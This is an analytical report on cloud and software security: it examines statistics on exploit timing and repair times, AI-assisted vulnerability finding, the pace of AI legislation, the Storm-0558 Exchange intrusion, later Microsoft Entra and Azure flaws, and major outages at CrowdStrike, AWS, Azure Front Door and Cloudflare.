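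In *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, Gerlach (2026) describes how two researchers, Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft, used AI agents to find more than 100 exploitable flaws in widely used driver software in 30 days, at about $4 per flaw. Elsewhere, the two say they reported 15 critical flaws to eight companies and only one was repaired. The sample is small and comes from people who sell security services, but it suggests that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

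AI can also help prove that software is free of whole classes of flaw. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program can verify each logical step in such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs in the software before it could complete the proof. This kind of work used to be very slow. Proving that the core of one operating system, seL4, was correct took 20 person-years.

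Each proof covers only the property it states. One establishes that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not protect against a stolen password or a faulty cloud setting. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Perfect software would not have prevented most of the others. The proofs could matter more for a hyperscale provider, because one flaw in its shared software can expose many tenants.

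### The claim that attackers now need only ten hours

*Closing the AI Security Gap* states that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The figures appear to come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig launched with collaborators in March 2026. The wiki page on the clock has an earlier copy of its table, which gives the same figure for 2022 but nine hours for 2026.

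According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, the clock starts when the US national vulnerability database publishes a flaw and stops at the first confirmed sign of its use in an attack. This leaves out the time between discovery and publication, which can last months and which makers often use to prepare a fix. An earlier version of Zero Day Clock stopped when demonstration code first became public, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack.

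Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives the yearly figures as they stood in May 2026. The table shows them alongside Google's series, which *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) collects from successive reports. Google measures from the release of a patch, so a negative number means attacks began before the patch was available.

| Year of flaw | Flaws in the clock | Clock, median days | Clock, average days | Google, average days |
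|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 63 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 | 44 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 | 32 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 5 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | −1 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | −7 |
| 2026 (part) | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | No figure |

The clock's headline figure for 2022 is a mean, and it is much higher than that year's median of 68 days. A few flaws with very long delays can raise the mean, even though the clock discards the most extreme 5% at each end. The security company Rapid7 (2023) found a median of one day in 2022 among 50 notable flaws and attacks.

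The ten-hour figure for 2026 is even less stable, since it was a snapshot from May based on only 44 flaws. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* gives about a day. By August, Gerlach was quoting minus 23 hours, and the 2022 figure had fallen to 8.6 months.

A deeper problem is that recent flaws have had less time to be exploited, so their average leaves out exploits that come later. Suppose every year attackers use ten flaws, five of them ten days before publication and five two years after. The true average is 360 days. Six months into the year, only the five early cases are visible, so the average appears to be minus ten days even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. According to the clock's own site, this biases recent figures downward. Gerlach argues that the bias cannot produce a negative number, but the example shows that it can.

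The clock's data for the early years has the opposite fault. *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a blog post by a specialist who works on a commercial vulnerability database, objects that hardly anyone kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, opened its list only in November 2021. The clock treats the date CISA listed a flaw as the date of the attack, so without a better date, a 2018 flaw that attackers used within a week would seem to have taken them more than three years. The specialist also found that the clock and the commercial database differ widely on how many flaws attackers used before disclosure. For 2024, the clock had 320 and the database had 89.

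Google's series is more modest, but it also shows a large fall, from 63 days to minus seven, and it comes from a company that investigates attacks itself. So it is reasonable to conclude that attackers now use important flaws much sooner than in 2018, but not that the time has shrunk from months to hours since 2022.

AI is unlikely to be the main cause of that fall. The clock's median had already dropped to about five days for flaws from 2023, and no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks until 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Part of the drop probably comes from better record-keeping and from attackers' growing use of flaws that nobody else knows about.

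All these figures describe a small minority of flaws. The clock covers about 3,500, or 1.5%, of the roughly 235,000 flaws that the US database has published since 2018, and nobody has confirmed an attack using any of the others.

### How long repairs take

Repairs have not sped up nearly as much. *The find-fix asymmetry* uses yearly reports from Edgescan, a company that tests its customers' systems. In the reports for 2019 onwards, the average time to repair a serious flaw in a web application has ranged from about 48 to 76 days, with no lasting improvement. It was just under 55 days in 2025. Gerlach gives a median of about 20 days for an organisation to test and install a fix.

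*The find-fix asymmetry* plots Edgescan's times against Google's and concludes that attackers have been ahead since about 2020. The comparison is suggestive, but the two datasets cover different flaws. Google counts flaws in widely used products that attackers are known to have exploited, while Edgescan mostly counts weaknesses in companies' own applications, many of which attackers will never notice. A proper comparison would track the same flaws from publication to attack and to repair.

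Faster patching would still prevent many attacks. Gerlach cites a Google analysis of flaws that were first exploited after a patch was available. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A company that installed every patch within a week would have been ahead of attackers for about seven in ten of these flaws, but with a 55-day delay it would have been too late for most.

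Fast patching can't stop attacks on a flaw that has no patch yet. Defenders then have to detect the intruder or limit how far a break-in can spread. Mandiant's figures on detection are mixed. Organisations discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% the year before, but Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the typical intruder stayed hidden for 14 days, up from 11. Long-running espionage accounts for much of that increase.

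### Attack counts in autumn 2026

More recent records suggest that conditions changed in the second half of 2026. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

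Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily average rose at least sevenfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52.

The Japanese figures count reports, not attacks. One break-in at a shared supplier can oblige many of its customers to report, and publicity can lead companies to look harder for breaches they would have missed before. Many of the incidents are thought to involve AI, but investigators often cannot tell what tools an intruder used. Sixteen days is also a short period. Even so, a rise of this size is hard to explain by reporting habits alone, and it is consistent with the British account.

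### How long AI laws take

Legislative records give exact dates, but the measured time depends on the starting point. The table counts from each law's formal proposal to the day it came, or will come, into force.

| Law | Proposed | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

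The 12-month figure for California understates how long the process took. The same senator introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and it was vetoed that September. Counting from that first bill, California needed about 23 months to get a law on frontier labs into force. But the senator added SB 53's main duties for labs only in July 2025, and they took effect within six months, so a legislature can move quickly once it agrees on what to do.

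The EU's 39 months understate the wait, because the Act's duties take effect in stages. The duties for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier labs build, began to apply in August 2025, 51 months after the proposal. The original proposal hardly considered such models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months into the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for the technology to a bill already before them. This is a clear case of the pacing problem, but it also shows that lawmakers can respond to new information during a slow procedure.

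These periods exclude the time between the first signs of a problem and the first draft of a law. They also don't measure how well a law works once in force, or for how long.

### What a model can gain while a law is pending

A measure that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) over *T* months. Over 24 months, a doubling time of eight months gives three doublings, or eightfold growth, while a doubling time of four months gives six, or 64-fold growth.

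| Time to make the law | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 8-fold |
| 18 months | 4.8-fold | 14-fold | 23-fold |
| 24 months | 8-fold | 34-fold | 64-fold |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, since halving it squares the growth factor. Shortening it from 4.7 months to four, a change within the uncertainty of AISI's estimate, nearly doubles the result over two years. The calculation assumes that the trend continues, and AISI warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a law of nature.

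A 64-fold longer time horizon does not mean 64 times as much danger, because harm also requires someone who wants to attack, access to a capable model without effective safeguards, and a vulnerable target with something to lose. These do not automatically increase with the time horizon, and defenders have access to similar models.

The effect of a longer horizon also depends on its starting length. A 64-fold increase from one minute gives about an hour, which would worry few security teams. The same increase from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives 17 hours, close to the 20 hours AISI estimates for taking over a small company network. Danger can therefore rise very little for a long time, then sharply once models can finish attacks they could previously only partly complete. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor solved it every time, although their results on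 Irregular's challenges differed much less.

Harm from attacks and AI capability can grow at very different rates. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown about sixfold during 2025. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a fix existed, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. In Japan, by contrast, the daily rate of breach reports rose at least sevenfold in about six months, between spring and October 2026. Even with a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would have grown less than threefold over that period.

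## Intrusions at cloud providers that reached their customers

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading other people's email with login tokens it had forged. Several investigators have linked the group to the Chinese state. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government body of officials and outside experts, investigated major security incidents. Microsoft cooperated fully with the review, and the board also questioned victims, US agencies and rival cloud providers.

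### Why a consumer key opened business mailboxes

Microsoft created the stolen signing key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer system. Staff replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage in 2021 that was linked to this manual process. It had no automatic alerts for the age of active keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

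It should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Business customers have a separate identity service, now called Entra ID and formerly Azure AD, with its own keys. Four steps led from the consumer key to business email:

1. Customers wanted one place where their applications could look up the public keys of both systems, so Microsoft published a shared list.
2. Microsoft did not adequately update the software that services use to check tokens, so some services could not tell the two kinds of key apart.
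3. Storm-0558 wrote tokens that named people at the organisations it was spying on and signed them with the consumer key.
4. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, found that the signature matched a key on the list. It did not check which system the key came from, and it opened the mailbox.

Together, the key and the checking flaw gave the intruders access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The key by itself would have let them read only consumer email, but they could not have signed anything without it.

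### What the intruders took and who noticed

Storm-0558 entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, which probably belonged to people connected with those organisations. The organisations included the US State and Commerce departments, three think tanks and four foreign government bodies. The individuals included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State travelled to Beijing. The board's chronology mentions only 13 State Department accounts.

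Security staff at the State Department noticed odd activity in their mail system on 15 June. The next day, an alert rule they had named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The rule used a log of each time a program opened a mail item, and it flagged programs that did not normally do so. It had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

The department had this log only because it paid for a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. The US agency CISA later recreated the email theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Microsoft had not collected such entries for the Commerce Department, which did not have the licence. The company first told Commerce that the intruders had arrived on 21 June, but other records later showed that they had been there since at least 6 June.

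This fits the externality argument well, because Microsoft lost control of its own key but the stolen email belonged to its customers, who had to pay extra for the log that exposed the theft. By the time the board reported, Microsoft had stopped charging for such detailed logs. Free logs would still not have been enough for everyone, because few organisations that had them examined them closely, and smaller ones would struggle to do so.

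Microsoft needed ten days after the State Department's call to understand what was happening. At first it assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised employees' devices. British investigators followed its early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out not to help. On 26 June, Microsoft discovered that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key, although its own identity system had not issued them.

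Some victims did not trust the warnings they received. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, got an email from Microsoft asking him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, but did not learn that someone had been in his account until the FBI told him a month later.

### How the key was stolen

Microsoft tested 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023, it published what it called the most probable explanation. A system had crashed in 2021, the automatic crash record had accidentally included the key, and staff had moved that record to a less protected network. Storm-0558 had broken into an engineer's account with access to that network.

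Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash record containing the key. It told the board so in November 2023 but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board reasonably disagreed, because customers will judge their own risk differently if they believe that the provider has found and fixed the flaw.

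Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of its engineers access to Microsoft's corporate network, without noticing that Storm-0558 already controlled the engineer's device. The group spent part of 2021 in the network, looking for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, but has no direct evidence.

When the board finished its review in March 2024, nobody outside the group knew how or when it had obtained the key, or whether it had taken others, and Microsoft did not have the logs to find out. The earliest known access to the stolen email was on 15 May, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intruders may have begun earlier.

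### The board's verdict

The US government published the report on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It gave seven grounds:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion to succeed.
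2. It did not notice the theft of its key and had to hear from a customer that something was wrong.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021, Microsoft let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company join its network.
5. It left inaccurate public statements about the incident uncorrected for months.
6. Another state's hackers broke into its corporate systems in a separate incident, which it disclosed in January 2024.
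7. Microsoft's products support national security, the economy and public health, so the company must meet the highest standards.

The third ground is the most persuasive because it shows that better protection was practical. Google told the board that it records many of its login tokens in a database when it issues them, which lets it reject a token it never issued. Amazon described a system in which each request carries its own signature and authorises only one specific action. Oracle requires each tenant to have its own pair of keys. Each of these methods would have made a single stolen key much less useful. However, the comparison rests largely on the rivals' own descriptions, and the board examined only Microsoft's systems in light of an actual break-in.

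The seventh ground sets the standard for judging Microsoft and is not evidence of a failure. The sixth concerns an incident outside the scope of the board's review. The intruders in that incident belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They read sensitive corporate email. About two months after the first disclosure, Microsoft said they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

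The board's account does not establish that Midnight Blizzard later entered customers' tenants, but source code can help an intruder prepare to do so. The board reports that a group linked to Storm-0558 broke into Google and other companies in 2009 and looked for the source code of login systems and the places where companies kept their keys. A break-in that at first seems to have affected only the provider can therefore matter to customers years later.

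None of the failures in the 2023 case depended on new technology. The consumer identity system was more than 20 years old, and Microsoft had already automated key replacement in its business system. The case supports the claim that security practice falls behind, but the cause was neglected maintenance rather than the pace of AI.

### Microsoft's response

Between late June and early July 2023, Microsoft revoked the key, repaired the checking flaw and replaced its other signing keys. In November it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to improve its security. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who served on the board, describes the programme as part of Microsoft's broader response and reports "significant effort" by the company to repair old systems.

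Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for 11 months and calls it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that description because Microsoft did not halt development of its main products, as it had to during a security drive in 2002. The board had similarly recommended that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements. Thurrott nevertheless thinks the company seems sincere about doing better.

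Several of the reported changes address weaknesses the board identified. The table draws on the 2025 report and Microsoft's list of progress by objective, which goes up to November 2025.

| Weakness the board found | What Microsoft has since reported |
|---|---|
| Staff had stopped replacing consumer signing keys | Automatic replacement, with keys in protected hardware |
| Services checked tokens with many different pieces of software | Standard software checks more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft |
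| One key signed tokens for every consumer account | Narrower keys for many key types |
| Logs could not show how the key left | More than 72% of services record security events in the standard format |
| Providers did not always publish flaws they had repaired themselves | 53 public entries since January 2025 for cloud flaws that needed no action by customers |

The overall programme has moved more slowly. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) reported that five of 28 objectives were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. By the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), 32 months after the announcement, only three had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. Some objectives, such as preparing for quantum computers, would take any company years.

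All these figures come from Microsoft, and most measure how widely it has installed a safeguard, not how well the safeguard resists an attacker. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login now covers 99.97% of user and device pairs at the company. This improves protection against stolen passwords, but it would not have stopped the forged tokens of 2023. Coverage of 94% can also sound safer than it is, since an attacker will look for a service among the other 6%.

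### The Entra ID flaw of July 2025

In July 2025, a security researcher found a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID that could have given an outsider administrator control of almost any organisation's tenant. *One Token to rule them all*, the researcher's blog post from that September, describes the flaw. Microsoft's services used a type of internal token to act on a user's behalf when they communicated with each other. An old interface for managing Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from, so a token the researcher had obtained in a test tenant worked in other tenants.

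The 2025 flaw resembles the one in 2023. Exchange Online had failed to check which identity system a key belonged to, and the old interface failed to check which tenant a token belonged to. In both cases, a service accepted a genuine-looking token outside the area where it should have been valid. The 2025 flaw was in some ways worse because an attacker would not have needed to steal a signing key.

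Customers could not have protected themselves, because the internal tokens were exempt from the access rules that customers set. An intruder could have read a tenant's list of users and settings without leaving a record in the tenant. Changes would usually have left a record, but it would have appeared to show an administrator making them.

An attacker could also have used the flaw to move from one organisation to another. Companies often give guest accounts to each other's staff, and access to one tenant would have helped an attacker enter the guests' home tenants. The researcher estimates that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what was needed to compromise most tenants. This is an inference, because the researcher tested the individual steps only in tenants available for testing, but the reasoning is plausible.

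The probable exceptions were the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which use their own signing keys. The researcher could not test this without access to one. If these clouds were exceptions, that supports the idea that dividing a service into isolated sections can limit the reach of a single flaw.

Microsoft received the report on 14 July, fixed the flaw worldwide on 17 July, and added further restrictions in August. According to the researcher, Microsoft's internal records showed no sign that anyone had misused the flaw. This is meaningful evidence because Microsoft can see activity that its customers cannot, but outsiders can do little to check it.

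The quick repair is some evidence against a simple version of the externality argument, since the flaw mainly endangered customers. But Microsoft was also under pressure, because the board had publicly criticised it 15 months earlier and the researcher who found the flaw was about to speak at two of the best-known security conferences.

### Breaches in 2026

Microsoft confirmed two intrusions affecting customers in November 2026. The more serious one exploited a flaw in Azure API Management, a gateway that controls how programs reach an organisation's internal services and often stores the passwords and keys for those services. *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Microsoft identified the flaw on 18 November and closed it the next day. By then, intruders may have obtained some customers' secrets.

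The victims include the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi. Norway's National Security Authority confirmed that the attackers had also hit other sectors and organisations outside the country. *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms* (Kovacs, 2026) also names both companies and mentions victims in other sectors. *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the attacker as unknown.

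Microsoft and its customers share responsibility for the API Management breach, because a flaw in the service and the customers' settings combined to expose the secrets. Microsoft had to repair the flaw, but it says that only older "Classic" versions of the service were vulnerable, and only where customers had not followed its security advice. Those customers had left out a recommended network restriction or stored secrets in the gateway instead of in a separate vault.

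The second intrusion affected Entra Connect Health, a service that administrators use to monitor their identity systems. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data*, says that Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July, discovered it on 9 November and fixed it on 19 November. The intruders could read administrators' email addresses and basic details about tenants, but could not change anything. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, points out that the main danger to customers is phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access.

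Microsoft introduced this flaw less than two weeks after publishing its July 2026 progress report, and took 109 days to find it. A security programme that repairs old systems does not prevent new errors, and its usefulness depends partly on how quickly the company finds them.

*Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in August 2026 someone claimed to have taken millions of records from the Azure tenants of large companies, including McDonald's and Vodafone. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that Microsoft was breached, because a thief with each customer's password could have taken the same records.

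In late November, Reuters reported a breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, warn that the breach could endanger tactical, personnel and logistics data. Holt (2026), citing Reuters in *Hackers reportedly infiltrated the Air Force's cloud systems*, writes that staff discovered the intrusion within the previous month during upgrade work. ThreatRoundup (2026), in *Air Force’s Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks*, adds that one source blamed an unidentified software flaw, and that software updates and the transfer of applications to the platform had stalled.

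The Air Force declined to comment on the affected systems. Nobody has publicly established who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they took any data. All three articles are based on the same Reuters report, so they are not independent confirmations.

Cloud One is a shared platform for military applications, not a hyperscale provider. The breach is relevant because many applications depend on the platform, so one intrusion could affect all of them. But it is not known whose software contained the flaw, and the breach is not evidence that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft failed.

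### How far each failure could have reached

| Case | Potential reach | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online, 2023 | Essentially every Exchange Online account | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Almost every Entra ID tenant | No known victims |
| Entra Connect Health, 2026 | Basic details of tenants using the service | Some tenants, number unknown |
| Azure API Management, 2026 | Classic versions without the recommended settings | Several Norwegian organisations and others abroad, total unknown |
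| Cloud One, 2026 | Military applications on the platform | Unknown |

In 2023, Storm-0558 could have reached far more accounts than it is known to have reached, and technical barriers do not explain the difference. Microsoft told the board that the group had been selective, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. Reading a few diplomats' mail may go unnoticed for years, but opening a million mailboxes would probably set off an alarm. Better detection can therefore limit a breach even before anyone is caught, because it makes wide access riskier.

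Other attackers may target more victims. A criminal group seeking ransom payments gains more with each additional victim and may not mind being discovered once it has locked or copied the data. The small number of victims in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if such a group obtained a similar key.

The table's figure for potential reach in 2023 may be too low. The board found that the stolen key could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity service, including other companies' applications as well as Microsoft's own, if those applications failed to check tokens properly. Microsoft is confident from its logs that the intruders used the key only for email.

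A frontier AI lab that uses such an identity service is as exposed as any other customer. Model weights are too large to be stored in a mailbox, but a lab's messages can contain algorithmic insights, and the State Department's losses show how much an intruder can take from email alone.

### The case for a central fix

In July 2025, Microsoft protected every affected tenant three days after learning of the flaw, without customers having to do anything. If each organisation had needed to install the fix itself, half would still have been exposed almost three weeks after its release, assuming they patched at the typical pace.

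The 2023 case supports the same conclusion. After Microsoft revoked one key, it almost immediately saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing to regain access to the mailboxes. Because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the revoked key, any token signed with it had to be forged, which let Microsoft identify victims across the whole service. If the 22 affected organisations had run separate mail servers, they might never have learned that they had the same intruder.

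But a provider can fix only what it has found. The intruders had access to Exchange Online for at least a month before a customer noticed them, and the Entra Connect Health flaw existed for nearly four months. A central fix works best for a near miss such as the 2025 flaw, and less well for espionage, because it cannot undo the harm once an intruder has read or copied an email.

Microsoft closed the API Management flaw in a day, but the stolen passwords and keys remained valid because they belonged to customers' own systems. Norway's security authority advised everyone who used the service to assume that their secrets were compromised and to replace them all. Customers had to do this themselves, and some will have done so much later than others.

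A faulty change to a provider's central systems can also affect every customer at once. Fear of this contributed to the 2023 intrusion, because Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys after a major outage. Maintenance that keeps customers safe can therefore also disrupt their service. Automatic replacement reduces this conflict because staff no longer have to choose between risking an outage and keeping an old key, but the automatic system still has to work reliably.

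A large provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, which makes using one a strong defence against ordinary flaws, since these are common and many organisations repair them slowly. It is a much weaker defence against a patient intruder who steals a signing key, because the provider may not know that it has anything to fix.

### How often this happens

These cases prove that an intrusion at a large provider can reach many customers, but they do not show how often this happens across the industry. They include five intrusions at Microsoft since 2021, at least three of which reached customers. These figures are minimums for one company, and they do not show that Amazon or Google had fewer, since no public board has investigated either in the same depth.

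The number of undiscovered cases matters most. Three intrusions at Microsoft are known to have reached customers over this period, but if only one in five is discovered, the true number is about 15. The 2023 intrusion was discovered because one customer had bought an optional log, written its own alert rule and taken a doubtful alarm seriously. It is easy to imagine a similar intrusion in which no customer did all three.

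Some breaches also get more publicity than others. The 2023 victims included a cabinet secretary and an ambassador, which helps explain why the US government ordered a full review. The Entra Connect Health breach drew attention partly because someone posted on Reddit the notice Microsoft had sent to administrators. A breach of less prominent customers could easily stay out of the public record if nobody shares the notice.

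Counts of flaws do not solve the problem either. Cloud providers have not always published flaws that they could repair without their customers' help. Microsoft's 53 entries since January 2025 make such flaws more visible, so a rising count could mean better disclosure rather than worse security. Customers also cannot learn from an entry whether anyone used the flaw before Microsoft repaired it.

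## Outages of shared infrastructure and what they cost

Outages leave a fuller public record than breaches because customers notice them at once and providers usually publish an explanation. They show how far a failure at one company can spread even when nobody intends it to. Most explanations come from the providers, who know more about what failed in their own systems than about what their customers lost.

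### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for intruders. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike also sends out small files that describe new attack techniques, so it can respond to attackers without changing the software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company released one of these files, which was faulty, at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024.

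The error was five months old by then, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024):

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of description with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests and the first few files allowed any value in the 21st field. The software therefore never tried to read it, and the error stayed hidden.
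3. One description in the July file required a particular value in that field. CrowdStrike's checking program also worked on the basis of 21 values, so it found nothing wrong.
4. Customers' machines tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

A faulty CrowdStrike file sent more than 8 million Windows systems into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike had not tried the file on a small group of customers first. It has since begun releasing such files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

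CrowdStrike could not repair its customers' machines centrally, because computers that crash while starting cannot reliably download a fix. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, the number of machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

### The Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lost part of its northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025. The trouble started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how an automated system erased the address:

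1. One program regularly writes new lists of addresses, and three independent copies of a second program put the lists into use.
2. One copy was working unusually slowly through an old list. Meanwhile, another copy finished applying a newer list and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new list with its old one. It had checked that its list was current, but only before it started.
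4. The other copy then deleted the old list, which was now in use. DynamoDB's address record was empty, and the automation could not repair it.

AWS runs three copies so that the system survives if one fails, but in this case the fault came from the way two working copies interacted.

Engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the region needed almost 12 more to recover. AWS uses short leases to track the physical servers that can host new virtual machines. Renewing them depends on DynamoDB, so many expired while it was down. When the database returned, AWS had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out, and engineers had no established procedure for this. New virtual machines later started without working network connections, which led automatic health checks to take healthy equipment out of service. Virtual machines that were already running stayed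 up throughout.

Customers also had trouble logging in to AWS's management console in regions outside Virginia, and a defect made a data-analysis service rely on Virginia for one of its login checks worldwide. For nearly three hours, customers could not open or view support cases. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counts 142 affected services. Users also lost access to ChatGPT, the AI search service Perplexity and the payment app Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025).

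### The Azure Front Door failure later that month

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications from more than 200 sites around the world, failed on 29 October 2025. Microsoft's review, reproduced in Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025), traces the failure to a sequence of valid changes that customers made to their settings. Two versions of Microsoft's software processed these changes and together produced data that crashed the servers.

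Microsoft guards against this by releasing new settings in stages, and each stage has to look healthy before the next begins. But a stage lasted only about a minute, and the crash took about five minutes to appear. The settings had reached most sites by 15:39 UTC, two minutes before the first servers failed. By then the system had also saved the faulty settings as its "last known good" copy, which it keeps for emergencies.

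Engineers had to edit that copy by hand, and service returned to normal after 8 hours and 24 minutes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), who work on the service at Microsoft, explain in *Azure Front Door* that reloading hundreds of thousands of customer configurations took about four and a half of those hours. They also describe a smaller failure on 9 October, when staff bypassed the safeguard during a manual clean-up.

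The failure on 29 October disrupted Microsoft 365, parts of the Entra ID identity service and some of Microsoft's security products. Customers had trouble opening support cases online or by phone. One customer, Rise Up, recorded an incident of almost 16 hours, nearly twice Microsoft's figure, though its staff may have waited until morning to close the incident.

### The Cloudflare failure of November 2025

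Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025 it changed access permissions in a database as part of work to make it more secure and reliable. A query that builds a file for detecting automated visitors then began to return duplicate entries. The file grew past a fixed limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed on machines across the network. Cloudflare (2025) says most traffic was flowing again after about three hours and all systems were normal after nearly six. The outage affected services including X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cisco ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages.

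Staff at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare had updated only part of the database, so every five minutes the query could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence. Most customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed.

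### Fast updates as a common cause

| Failure | First fault | Known reach | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A file that required a missing value | More than 8 million Windows machines | Ten days to reach about 99% |
| AWS, October 2025 | An automated system that erased an address | 142 services, mainly in one region | 14.5 hours |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Settings that crashed servers after a delay | All Front Door sites and many Microsoft services | 8.4 hours |
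| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Duplicate entries in an automatically built file | Most traffic on the network | 3 hours for most traffic, 6 for everything |

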